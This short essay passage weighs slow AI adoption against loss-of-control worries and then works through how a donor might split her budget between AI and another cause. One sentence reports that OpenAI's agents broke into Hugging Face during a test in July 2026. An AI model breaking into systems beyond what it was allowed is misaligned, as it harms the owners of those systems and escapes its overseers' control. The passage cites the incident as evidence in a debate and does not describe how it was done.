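*AI is not normal technology* replies that gradual effects do not show that AI is like past technologies, since an unprecedented technology could also start slowly. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this reply. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, so the danger did not depend on whether customers had learned to use them. Slow adoption is therefore better evidence about jobs and economic growth than about loss of control. However, the damage from the attack was small, and engineers fixed the flaws, as they usually do after accidents with normal technologies.

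One product is also a poor test of either view. Some readers accepted the view that AI is a normal technology because GPT-5 disappointed them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cautions them that a single release should not change their expectations so much. The same applies to an impressive release. Better tests would be whether AI keeps speeding up its own development and whether serious accidents become more frequent as systems improve.

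A donor can divide her budget without deciding who is right. Suppose her 9-to-1 judgement in AI's favour assumed that AI would certainly transform the world soon, and she now gives that only a 10% chance and assumes AI work has no value otherwise. The ratio becomes 0.9 to 1, and AI's share of her budget falls from 90% to 47%. Suppose also that the other cause pays off in years 11 to 20, and she lowers her estimate of the yearly chance that AI makes it irrelevant from 10% to 3%. That cause becomes about three times as valuable, and AI's share falls to 23%.
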